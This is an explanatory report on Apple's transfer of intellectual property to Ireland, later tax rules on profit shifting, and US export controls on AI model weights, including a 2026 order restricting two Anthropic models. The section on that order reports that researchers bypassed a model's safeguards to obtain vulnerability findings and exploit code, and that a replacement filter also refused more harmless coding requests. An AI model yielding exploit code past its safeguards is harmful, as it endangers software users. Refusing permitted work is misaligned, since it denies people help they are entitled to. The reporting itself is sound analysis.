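The official figures do not identify Apple, and the Central Statistics Office withheld some of its usual data to protect the companies' confidentiality. Its *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the jump to companies that relocated entire balance sheets to Ireland, and intellectual property made up most of what they moved. Frank lists other candidates: AerCap, which moved an aircraft fleet worth €35 billion to Ireland, and the medical companies Medtronic and Allergan, which became Irish through mergers.

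Coffey inferred Apple's part from changes in the aggregate data. Debt within multinational groups rose by about €250 billion in the first quarter of 2015, as it would if an Irish company had borrowed from its own group to buy something extremely expensive. The combined stock of transport equipment and research assets rose by €260 billion, and aircraft could not explain much of that increase. Even a thousand second-hand wide-body jets at €30 million each would account for only €30 billion.

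The tax data also fit this account. Among companies with no taxable trading income left after deductions, gross trading profits rose by €26.5 billion in 2015 and available capital allowances rose by €25.6 billion. Royalty payments to other countries showed no similar jump, which counts against the "double Irish" as the explanation. In that older arrangement, an Irish company paid royalties to an affiliate in a tax haven. Coffey describes the change as the Irish company buying the rights it had previously rented.

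The closest thing to a confirmation is Apple's February 2017 filing with US regulators. Apple expected an accounting change to add as much as $9 billion of deferred tax assets (future tax savings), and said the amount would depend on how much intellectual property its subsidiaries had transferred to one another. If the full $9 billion relates to Irish allowances, it corresponds to $72 billion of future deductions at Ireland's 12.5% tax rate. But in the filing Apple did not mention Ireland in this connection or identify the subsidiaries involved.

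So Apple very likely moved its international rights to Ireland and used the allowances, but the details are much less certain. J. Richard Harvey, a law professor who had testified to the US Senate about Apple's earlier structure, told ICIJ that a transfer of more than $200 billion to a company such as AOE was "one strong possibility". Christensen and Clancy suggest that ASI sold the rights to AOE and that the holding company in Jersey may have lent the money. Nobody outside Apple and the tax authorities has published documents that show the sale or the loan.

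### Apple's reply

Apple said the reorganisation "did not reduce our tax payments in any country" and was meant to preserve tax payments to the United States. It said that it paid Ireland's 12.5% rate and that its Irish payments had "increased significantly", to $1.5 billion over three years, or 7% of all corporate income tax paid in Ireland. It would not tell ICIJ whether it had used the allowance.

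The payments probably increased, but not by much. Apple paid Ireland $400 million in 2014, the last year of the old structure. ICIJ takes the three years in which Apple paid $1.5 billion to be 2014 to 2016, which leaves an average of $550 million for each of the last two. Christensen and Clancy take them to be 2015 to 2017, which gives an average of $500 million a year. For comparison, ASI alone made about $25 billion of profit in 2014, and 12.5% of that is more than $3 billion. A company can truthfully say that it pays the 12.5% rate if it applies the rate to its profit after deductions.

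Christensen and Clancy's best-known estimate, which puts Apple's EU tax rate for 2015 to 2017 between 0.7% and 8.8%, is weaker than this comparison. Apple did not publish its EU profits, so for the low figure they used the $115 billion growth in cash and securities held by its foreign subsidiaries. That is most of the $133 billion that Apple earned before tax outside the United States. But they counted only the EU's estimated share of the tax paid, and reduced it further because the US Senate had found the tax in Apple's returns to be well below the provisions in its accounts some years earlier. Comparing nearly all of the foreign income with a fraction of the foreign tax inevitably produces a very low rate. Their estimate for all of Apple's non-US earnings, between 3.7% and 6.2%, is more reliable because it comes directly from the company's accounts.

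Apple's claim that no country lost tax also depends on what Ireland was owed before 2015. Coffey accepted the claim for Ireland, since it had not been taxing most of ASI's profit in 2014. But he noted that the European Commission thought Ireland should have been taxing that profit. On that view, the tax due on much the same profit fell from about €2.5 billion in 2014 to almost nothing in 2015.

This could matter under section 291A, which denies the allowance if a purchase lacks genuine commercial reasons and is part of a scheme with tax avoidance as a main purpose. Christensen and Clancy argue that, on the Commission's reasoning, Apple owed Ireland at least another €2.5 billion a year. Coffey was more doubtful, because the tax authority would have to show both that the purchase reduced Apple's tax and that it was not a genuine commercial transaction. The Court of Justice's 2024 judgment covered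 only rulings that applied up to 2014, so it did not settle whether the later deductions were lawful.

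## How did tax law respond, and did it work?

Apple's structures worked because tax authorities accepted the contracts between its companies and because rights could move within the group at little cost. Governments now have four main tools against such structures. They can tax profit where people do the work, charge a company when it moves an asset abroad, tax a parent on its subsidiaries' income, and set a minimum rate everywhere. Some of these rules predate the Apple case. The results so far are modest. By the best available estimate, the share of foreign profits that multinationals booked in tax havens for tax reasons fell from 36% in 2015 to 34% in 2023.

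### Who does the work

The OECD's guidelines on applying the arm's length principle inside a multinational group include a substance test for intangibles such as patents, brands and trade secrets. The test examines which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit the asset, a list that tax advisers shorten to DEMPE. According to The Tax Adviser, the test dates from a 2015 report in the OECD's project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS).

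Under this test, legal ownership alone does not entitle a company to the profit from an intangible (Tax Notes International, 2018). According to BDO's *Intangible-Related Profit Allocation within MNEs based on Key DEMPE Functions*, a company earns that profit to the extent that it performs and controls the important functions, controls the related risks, and has enough money to bear them.

Suppose Tamarisk Ireland, the invented subsidiary that owns its group's model weights, earns €1 billion a year in licence fees. Its two employees in Dublin keep records and renew contracts. Engineers and managers at the Californian parent build the models, protect them and decide what to develop next, while a Swedish affiliate finds the customers. If independent companies would charge €100 million for the Swedish work and €1 million for the Dublin work, the other €899 million belongs to the Californian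 parent for tax purposes, even though Tamarisk Ireland still owns the weights.

The EU Court of Justice divided Apple Sales International's profit only between the parts of that company. The OECD test also compares separate companies, so it could have allocated much of the profit to Apple Inc. in California. Apple's Irish companies paid more than half of the development costs but had nobody who controlled the risks.

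A group can still pass the test by moving the people who make the relevant decisions. If Tamarisk's senior researchers and product managers moved to Dublin and made those decisions there, more of the profit could stay in Ireland.

### Charging for the exit

In 1984 the US Congress was worried about companies that deducted their research costs at home and then moved the resulting technology abroad "at the point of profitability". It responded with section 367(d) of the Internal Revenue Code, which applies when a US company transfers an intangible asset to a foreign company in certain tax-free exchanges, typically to its own subsidiary in return for shares.

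The law treats the US company as if it had sold the asset for a series of payments that depend on how much the asset is used. The company must report those payments as income every year of the asset's useful life, even if the subsidiary pays nothing. The statute, as reproduced by Tax Notes, requires the amounts to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible".

In *Advance Payments of Annual Section 367(d) Inclusions*, Blessing (2022), an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lawyer, gives the example of a parent that has to report income of $10 million in the first year and $12 million in each of the next two. Its subsidiary pays nothing until the third year, when it pays $60 million. Of this, $34 million settles the three years. The parent cannot treat the other $26 million as an early payment of later years' income, because that income depends on the asset's future earnings.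 If the subsidiary transfers the asset to another company in the group, the yearly charge generally continues.

Section 367(d) does not cover a genuine sale or licence. For those, the IRS relies on its power to correct prices between related companies, but the correct price is hard to determine.

### What was Facebook's technology worth?

When a subsidiary joins a cost-sharing agreement like Apple's, US rules now also require it to pay for what the parent has already built, which tax lawyers call a buy-in payment. Apple's Irish company had paid nothing for this, but Facebook's Irish subsidiary did pay when it joined such an agreement in September 2010 and received the rights outside the United States and Canada. The US Tax Court addressed the dispute over the price in *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025).

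The IRS used the "income method", which compares what the subsidiary's business would be worth under two arrangements. In one, the subsidiary shares development costs and keeps the profit from its territory. In the other, it licenses the technology and earns an ordinary return for selling advertisements. The buy-in is the difference in value, so if the business would be worth $10 billion with cost sharing and $2 billion with a licence, the subsidiary should pay $8 billion.

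The valuation depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future income into a value today. A billion dollars due in ten years is worth about $322 million at 12% a year, but $196 million at the 17.7% the court chose. The two sides also disagreed about revenue forecasts and what a mere licensee would earn. Their valuations were far apart, and Facebook's main expert changed his during the case.

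| Valuation of the buy-in | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook, for its 2010 tax return | 6.3 |
| Facebook's expert, opening report | 8.6 |
| Facebook's expert, at trial | 5.9 |
| IRS | 19.9 |
| Court's estimate | 7.8 |

The IRS's expert calculated the licensee's return by adding 8% to costs, a figure from contracts between Facebook companies that were guaranteed against losses. The court preferred 13.9%, the median for a group of advertising and marketing companies that did bear risk. Judge Pugh wrote that the court had used the experts' evidence but was very skeptical of it.

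The IRS also pointed out that the Irish subsidiary had little capital of its own and could not have borne the risks it accepted. The court held that this was irrelevant under the cost-sharing regulations, which are based on what each company commits to pay and do from then on. Otherwise, the court said, an agreement between a parent and a new subsidiary would be pointless. US cost-sharing law therefore lets companies divide risk by contract in a way that would face closer scrutiny under the OECD test.

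The court's estimate was 24% above Facebook's figure and 61% below the IRS's. The court left the final number to later calculations. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Win in Long Tax Court Battle Also Has Upside for Facebook* (2025) called the ruling a split decision, although one analyst it quoted saw a "huge win for the IRS" because the court had upheld the agency's method and regulations. That precedent may be worth more to the IRS than the money in this case. But the ruling on this one transaction took almost 15 years and still depended on forecasts that nobody could verify in 2010.

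### Looking through to the American owner

Two other US rules make where a company is incorporated matter less. The US Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents* (Section 7874), which Congress passed in 2004, deals with inversions. It applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all of a US company's property, the US company's former shareholders end up with at least 60% of the new parent, and the group has no substantial business activities in the parent's country.

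Under section 7874, US tax law treats a new foreign parent as a US company if the old US company's shareholders end up with 80% or more of it. If Tamarisk Inc.'s shareholders simply exchanged their shares for those of a new Irish parent, they would own 100%, so the parent would still be taxed as a US company. If Tamarisk merged with a large foreign company and its shareholders kept 70% of the new parent, that parent would count as foreign. But for ten years, Tamarisk could not use losses or most other deductions to offset gains from transferring or licensing property to foreign affiliates. Section 7874 does not apply if the shareholders keep less than 60%.

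Apple kept its American parent, so section 7874 did not affect it. The US tax on foreign subsidiaries' income is more relevant to a structure like Apple's. The 2017 tax law ended the deferral that Apple had benefited from. It replaced the tax on subsidiaries' dividends with a yearly minimum tax on their income, which the parent owes whether or not they pay dividends.

Congress changed the tax rate on foreign subsidiaries' income in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes To International Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) explains that from 2026 a parent company deducts 40% of this income and pays the normal 21% rate on the rest, for an effective rate of 12.6%. It can then subtract 90% of the foreign tax on that income from its US tax. Congress also ended an exemption for income equal to a 10% return on foreign buildings and equipment.

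The new rate is higher than the previous 10.5% but lower than the 13.125% that would have applied in 2026 without the new law, so supporters and critics can accurately call the change either an increase or a cut.

### A 15% floor

More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with revenue above €750 million. Each country's rate is calculated separately. Suppose a group's Irish companies earn €1 billion and pay €125 million in tax. Their effective rate is 12.5%, so the top-up rate is 2.5%. The rules exempt a modest return on local wages and physical assets. If this exemption is €40 million, the top-up is 2.5% of the remaining €960 million, or €24 million. A company that holds valuable rights but has hardly any staff or buildings gets almost no exemption.

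Ireland can collect this €24 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country also declines, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". A low-tax country gains little by refusing to join, because another government may collect the tax instead. Ireland adopted a domestic top-up tax for accounting periods starting on or after 31 December 2023 and kept its 12.5% rate for smaller companies.

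President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2025. In *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri call this arguably his most consequential change to the international tax system. In January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt groups with a US parent from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), the justification was that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

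RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* notes that the exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes. US groups still owe these where they operate, so Ireland can continue to charge Apple's Irish companies 15%. Grant Thornton's *OECD side by side pillar 2* points out that the full rules also still apply for 2024 and 2025.

The next table shows how these rules combine for a US group that earns $100 from foreign customers in 2026. It excludes US state taxes and tax in the customers' countries, and treats the zero-tax territory as having no domestic top-up tax.

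| Where the group holds the rights | Foreign tax | US tax | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-tax territory | $0 | $12.60 | $12.60 |
| Ireland, 12.5% rate | $12.50 | $1.35 | $13.85 |
| Ireland, topped up to 15% | $15.00 | $0 | $15.00 |
| United States | $0 | $14.00 | $14.00 |

The last row uses the reduced US rate for income from exports. A large group now pays slightly more tax in Ireland than in the United States, and even a zero-tax territory saves it only $1.40. When Apple used its old structure, the US rate was 35% and Apple Sales International paid well under 1%.

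Companies can still save money on profit from American customers by shifting it to a subsidiary taxed at 12.6%, because the normal US rate is 21%. *Analyzing the International Provisions of 2025 tax reform* (2025), by the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, argues that this gap encourages companies to move both profits and production abroad.

### How much profit still moves?

Companies do not report how much profit they shift, so economists infer it. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, contains the longest recent series of estimates. They compare the ratio of profits to wages at foreign-owned and local companies in each tax haven. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies made about €8 of profit for every €1 of wages, while local companies made about €0.50. They assume the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting, so they count about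 €7.50 of the €8 as shifted.

This is a strong assumption, because a foreign drug company may really be more profitable than an Irish builder. Earlier work with the same method found that differences in industry, equipment and research spending did not explain the gap. The data also avoid a problem with the country-by-country reports that large groups file with tax authorities, which are another common source. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) explains that many reports for 2016 to 2019 counted dividends between affiliates as additional profit. Uncorrected, profits in tax havens could seem to fall in 2020 just because the reporting improved.

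| | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit shifted to havens, billions of dollars | 616 | 822 | 932 | 1,038 |
| Share of all foreign profits | 36.2% | 34.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| Share for US multinationals | 46% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| Share for other multinationals | 31% | 27% | 27% | 31% |

Gidron and colleagues conclude that recent reforms had a measurable effect. The share of foreign profits that was shifted rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1982 and 2015, then fell by about 0.3 points a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have passed 40% by 2023.

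The evidence for a turning point is weaker than that comparison suggests. The overall share was almost the same in 2023 as in 2018, and it rose by 2.5 points in the last year of the data. The post-2015 trend rests on nine yearly figures, and Gidron and colleagues say it does not prove that the reforms caused the change. An earlier paper by Wier and Zucman found no decline between 2015 and 2019.

The fall among US multinationals is clearer, and it began after the 2017 tax law. Other multinationals moved in the opposite direction, which makes it harder to see whether the OECD's project had a general effect. Gidron and colleagues suggest one reason is that the project mostly tried to improve enforcement of the arm's length principle, and studies find that the main effect of such enforcement seems to be more work for tax professionals.

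These estimates measure profits, not intellectual property, so they cannot show directly whether companies moved their rights back to the United States. US multinationals' foreign profits grew by 41% between 2015 and 2023, while those of other multinationals doubled. Returning rights could explain the slower growth, because the profit they produce would then be domestic. But weaker foreign sales or higher payments to the US parent could have the same effect.

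Evidence of a move towards countries with real operations is also limited. In Ireland, foreign companies' profits fell from about 800% of wages to 667%, so their payrolls grew faster than their profits. In Luxembourg the ratio rose from about 450% to 571%. Ireland still received more shifted profit than any other country in 2023, at $184 billion, up from $106 billion in 2015.

### Early results of the minimum tax

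The series ends in 2023, a year before the minimum tax began. The main source on the tax's effects is the OECD (2026), which estimates that it will reduce profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6% and raise global corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4% a year. These figures come from a model that compares the current rules with a world without the tax, and the OECD notes that the effects may take time.

The OECD's earlier forecast, in *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), was higher, with extra revenue of 6.5% to 8.1%, or $155 billion to $192 billion a year. Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* contrasts that forecast with an OECD estimate of 2.4% to 3.4% for 2024, and argues that the tax imposes large costs for little revenue. The 2024 estimate is a harsh test of a long-run forecast, because it covers a first year in which only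 some countries took part. But the OECD's new forecast is still between a third and a half lower than the old one.

The tax can discourage profit shifting even if it raises less revenue, because a company that moves profit from a zero-tax territory to Germany pays more ordinary tax and no top-up. The better test is how companies behave, and *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* provides early evidence by comparing groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. In 2024, effective tax rates rose for the groups that the tax covered, and the OECD found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. This comparison is much weaker evidence about a group of Apple's size, which has far more profit to move and more ways to move it.

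## What do US export rules attach to?

Ownership matters much less in US export law than in tax law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods, software and technology that may also have military uses, apply mainly to an item and its movements. Tamarisk, the invented AI developer, could transfer ownership of its model weights to its Irish subsidiary without exporting anything. Sending the subsidiary a copy would be an export, even though both companies belong to the same group.

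Customers abroad are harder to classify because they use a model without receiving a copy of it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

### Which items the rules cover

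The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover items in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign-made items, because these either contain more than a small share of controlled US content or were made using certain US technology or equipment.

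Tamarisk trained its model in Texas. The regulations cover the copy in Texas because it is in the United States, and the copies in Sweden and Singapore because the model came from the United States. Selling the weights to Tamarisk Ireland would not change where the copies are or where the model came from.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Companies can usually export items that are not on the list without a licence. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to foreign companies that BIS has blacklisted, and for certain military uses.

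BIS does not currently enforce any entry for model weights, so Tamarisk could normally send its weights to Dublin without a licence. But the weights are still a covered item and the upload is still an export, so BIS could start requiring one at short notice.

### Moving a copy, or showing it to someone

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". The bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers later movements between foreign countries. The table lists related terms.

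| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | Tamarisk uploads its weights from Texas to Dublin |
| Reexport | Sending a covered item from one foreign country to another | Tamarisk Ireland copies the weights from Sweden to Singapore |
| In-country transfer | A change of user or use within one foreign country | The data centre in Singapore gives its copy to a local company |
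| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | Tamarisk shows its training code to a Brazilian engineer in California |
| Deemed reexport | Releasing it abroad to a person from a third country | Tamarisk shows the code to an Indian engineer in Sweden |

The definition of an export has no exemption for transfers between companies in the same group. The route does not matter either. If the file passes through Ireland on its way to Singapore, Tamarisk has exported it to Singapore.

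A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. A company incorporated outside the United States is a foreign person, so Tamarisk Ireland would count as one even though its parent is American.

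The deemed-export rule applies to technology and source code but not to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Giving the weights file to a foreign engineer in California is therefore a deemed export if weights are technology, but not if they are object code. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself".

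This view seems better because weights, unlike object code, do not translate a program that somebody wrote. Copyright in weights is doubtful for the same reason.

Rozenshtein points out that if weights are treated as technology, a licence requirement for them would hardly affect ordinary customers but would affect the developer's foreign researchers. Some of those researchers might be the people who could fix whatever had worried the government. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* suggests that developers log access to sensitive systems and screen the staff who use them, as defence companies and national laboratories do.

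### Transferring only the title

Section 734.13 treats a change of ownership as an export only for spacecraft. A person in the United States exports certain satellites by transferring their registration, control or ownership to a foreign buyer. The reason is practical, since a satellite already in orbit is not shipped to its new owner. The reexport definition has a matching provision for sellers outside the United States.

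Neither definition extends this treatment to software or technology, so Tamarisk Inc. does not export its weights if it assigns them to Tamarisk Ireland and every copy stays in Texas.

A buyer usually wants more than legal title. If Tamarisk also delivers a copy, sends the training code or explains its methods on a video call, each of those acts may be an export. The buyer's identity can also matter, but only if there is an export. If BIS has put a foreign company on its Entity List, the main blacklist, an exporter may need a licence when that company is the purchaser, even if the goods go to someone else.

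Title also does not decide who must apply for the licence. The exporter must apply, and according to Just Security, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. At Tamarisk that is the Californian parent, whose staff run the servers, regardless of what the Irish company owns.

### Published and encrypted copies

Unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. A developer can remove its weights from export control by publishing them, although it then loses the secrecy that made them valuable. Licence terms could complicate this, because a ban on passing the file to anyone else would restrict dissemination, though a ban on some commercial uses does not obviously do so.

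Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion because its models were so widely available. That argument looks weak for the models themselves, because hundreds of millions of people could query Anthropic's public model but none of them could download it. Just Security makes a similar point about a model's answers, arguing that a reply written for one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the service.

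A company can also store a file abroad without exporting it if the file is securely encrypted. Section 734.18 requires end-to-end encryption that meets a recognised standard. The file must stay encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party may receive the means to decrypt it. The company must not intentionally store the file in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

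Tamarisk could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Singapore and the key in California. It could not rely on this exception for the copy that serves customers in Singapore, because the machines there must decrypt the weights to run them. Giving someone abroad the key, knowing they will use it to open the file, requires the same permission as sending them the file. For encrypted weights, then, the rule depends on full custody, which includes the ability to run the model.

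### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but BIS also announced a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models (those whose developers have not published the weights).

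The new control list entry, 4E091, applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, since keeping a weaker model secret would achieve little. BIS put the entry in the list's technology section, so it did not regard weights as object code. The rule also covered some weights that companies trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

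Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies were in Tier 1, most other countries were in Tier 2, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, were in Tier 3. Companies could not export controlled weights to Tier 3. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or a Tier 1 country could store them. Their data centres also had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and independence from risky suppliers.

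The headquarters test also applied to a company's ultimate parent, so a data-centre company in London would have failed if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. An arrangement like Apple's would therefore have made little difference. BIS would have looked past Tamarisk Ireland to the parent in San Francisco, and Tamarisk would have passed because of that parent. The rule also regulated the security of the building, and a contract or change of ownership could not improve that.

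Companies never had to comply with the rule, whose main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Earlier that month, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said a formal notice and a replacement would follow.

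More than a year later, the rule's legal status was less clear than the common description of it as rescinded suggests. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes 4E091 as an entry that BIS does not currently enforce. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) likewise refers to a policy of non-enforcement. For a developer, the practical effect is much the same as rescission, except that the government may be able to revive an existing entry faster than it could write a new one.

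### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's abilities as better than those of all but the most skilled human security experts.

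Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the requirement covered every destination and any foreign person "wherever located", and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

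This was an is-informed letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on one named company. Such letters take effect at once and are normally confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. The department had never used one to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

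Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any covered item if there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain or use it. Because this power extends to "any item", BIS did not need an entry for model weights on its control list.

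The letter's breadth is a difficulty because section 744.22 concerns intelligence services in particular countries, while the letter also covered a nurse in Canada. The government could reply that diversion can begin anywhere, since a Chinese agency might use an account in Toronto and Anthropic could not tell who its users were. But the agency could also use an American's account, which the order did not restrict. The risk of diversion is therefore a better reason to check customers than to restrict access by nationality.

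The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four House members asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the statute's process for identifying such technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice.

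Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a hearing in July, where he said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). That may be correct for section 744.22(b), but it does not explain how the department complied with section 4817, which has its own procedure.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) lists reports of a warning from Amazon's chief executive, fears about cybersecurity and concern over unauthorised Chinese access. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused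 to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but they are still the most specific public evidence because the government did not publish its assessment. Kessler told Congress only that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination".

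### Does remote use count as an export?

If the letter did not apply to ordinary customers, the dispute about danger would not matter. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, said the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. An API lets other companies' software use a model. If using a model is not an export of it, Anthropic needed a licence to send the weights abroad or show them to its foreign staff, but not to let customers use the model. Anthropic had good reason not to act on that reading, because a violation could bring criminal penalties.

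The case for the narrow reading is strong because customers receive only text. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a release has to reveal the technology. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained then that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one.

BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In the letter, BIS reversed advice on which much of the cloud industry had relied, and did not acknowledge doing so. The agency can change its position, though, and advisory opinions do not bind it as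 a regulation would.

The House also seems to have thought that existing law was too narrow. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. This is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and this one arose mainly from concern about Chinese companies renting American chips through the cloud.

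The government could reply that distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, gives a foreign laboratory part of what it would gain from the weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this.

Harvard Law Review argues by analogy with object code that access to a model should not count as a release of its weights just because the model could be distilled. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

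The analogy helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Distillation may also be much easier than reverse engineering, but it produces a different set of weights and doesn't give the distiller the originals. A Canadian lawyer who asks Fable 5 to check a contract is not distilling the model. Distillation is a reason to restrict customers who send huge numbers of systematic questions, and Anthropic can identify those customers without knowing their nationality.

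The government would do better to focus on models' answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a model gives a user in Russia working instructions for a controlled radar component, the developer has sent technology abroad, whether or not it released the weights.

Just Security describes tests suggesting that this can happen in practice. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without tricks, about several categories of military equipment. With help from an expert on military export rules, it judged that every model produced information those rules would probably control in at least one category. Nobody built the equipment to check whether the information was correct, so the tests don't show how useful it would be.

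This theory could make a developer responsible for an answer it never meant to give. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so being tricked is not automatically a defence. Developers would also find the theory very hard to comply with. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a user can misstate.

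Even so, answers are a poor basis for the order of 12 June. The letter named the two models but did not specify any type of answer or any controlled item the answers would help to make. Most of what a public model writes is not controlled technology. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That argument would depend on the disputed evidence about the filters.

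The regulations do cover some services. Section 744.6 restricts what US persons may do to support military-intelligence users in certain countries, even when no item is transferred. If the department knew that Chinese intelligence officers were using Fable 5, this rule would have fitted the problem better. It depends on who provides the support, and remote access could count as support whether or not it is an export. But the rule could not have justified cutting off every foreigner. Emergency economic powers, which come under a separate body of law, already cover some cloud services for Russia.

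Under the current wording, using a model remotely is probably not an export of the model, but a particular answer it gives can be an export of technology. This distinction did not help Anthropic's customers in June, because the company complied with the letter the day it arrived.

### Withdrawal without a ruling

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order for Mythos 5. In a letter dated 26 June, it dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate.

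The list of approved companies changed the connecting factor for Mythos 5 from citizenship to employer. On 12 June, a Singaporean engineer in San Francisco lost access because of her citizenship. Two weeks later, she could use Mythos 5, but only if she worked for an approved company. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the original order.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His letter mentioned Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the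 filter also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

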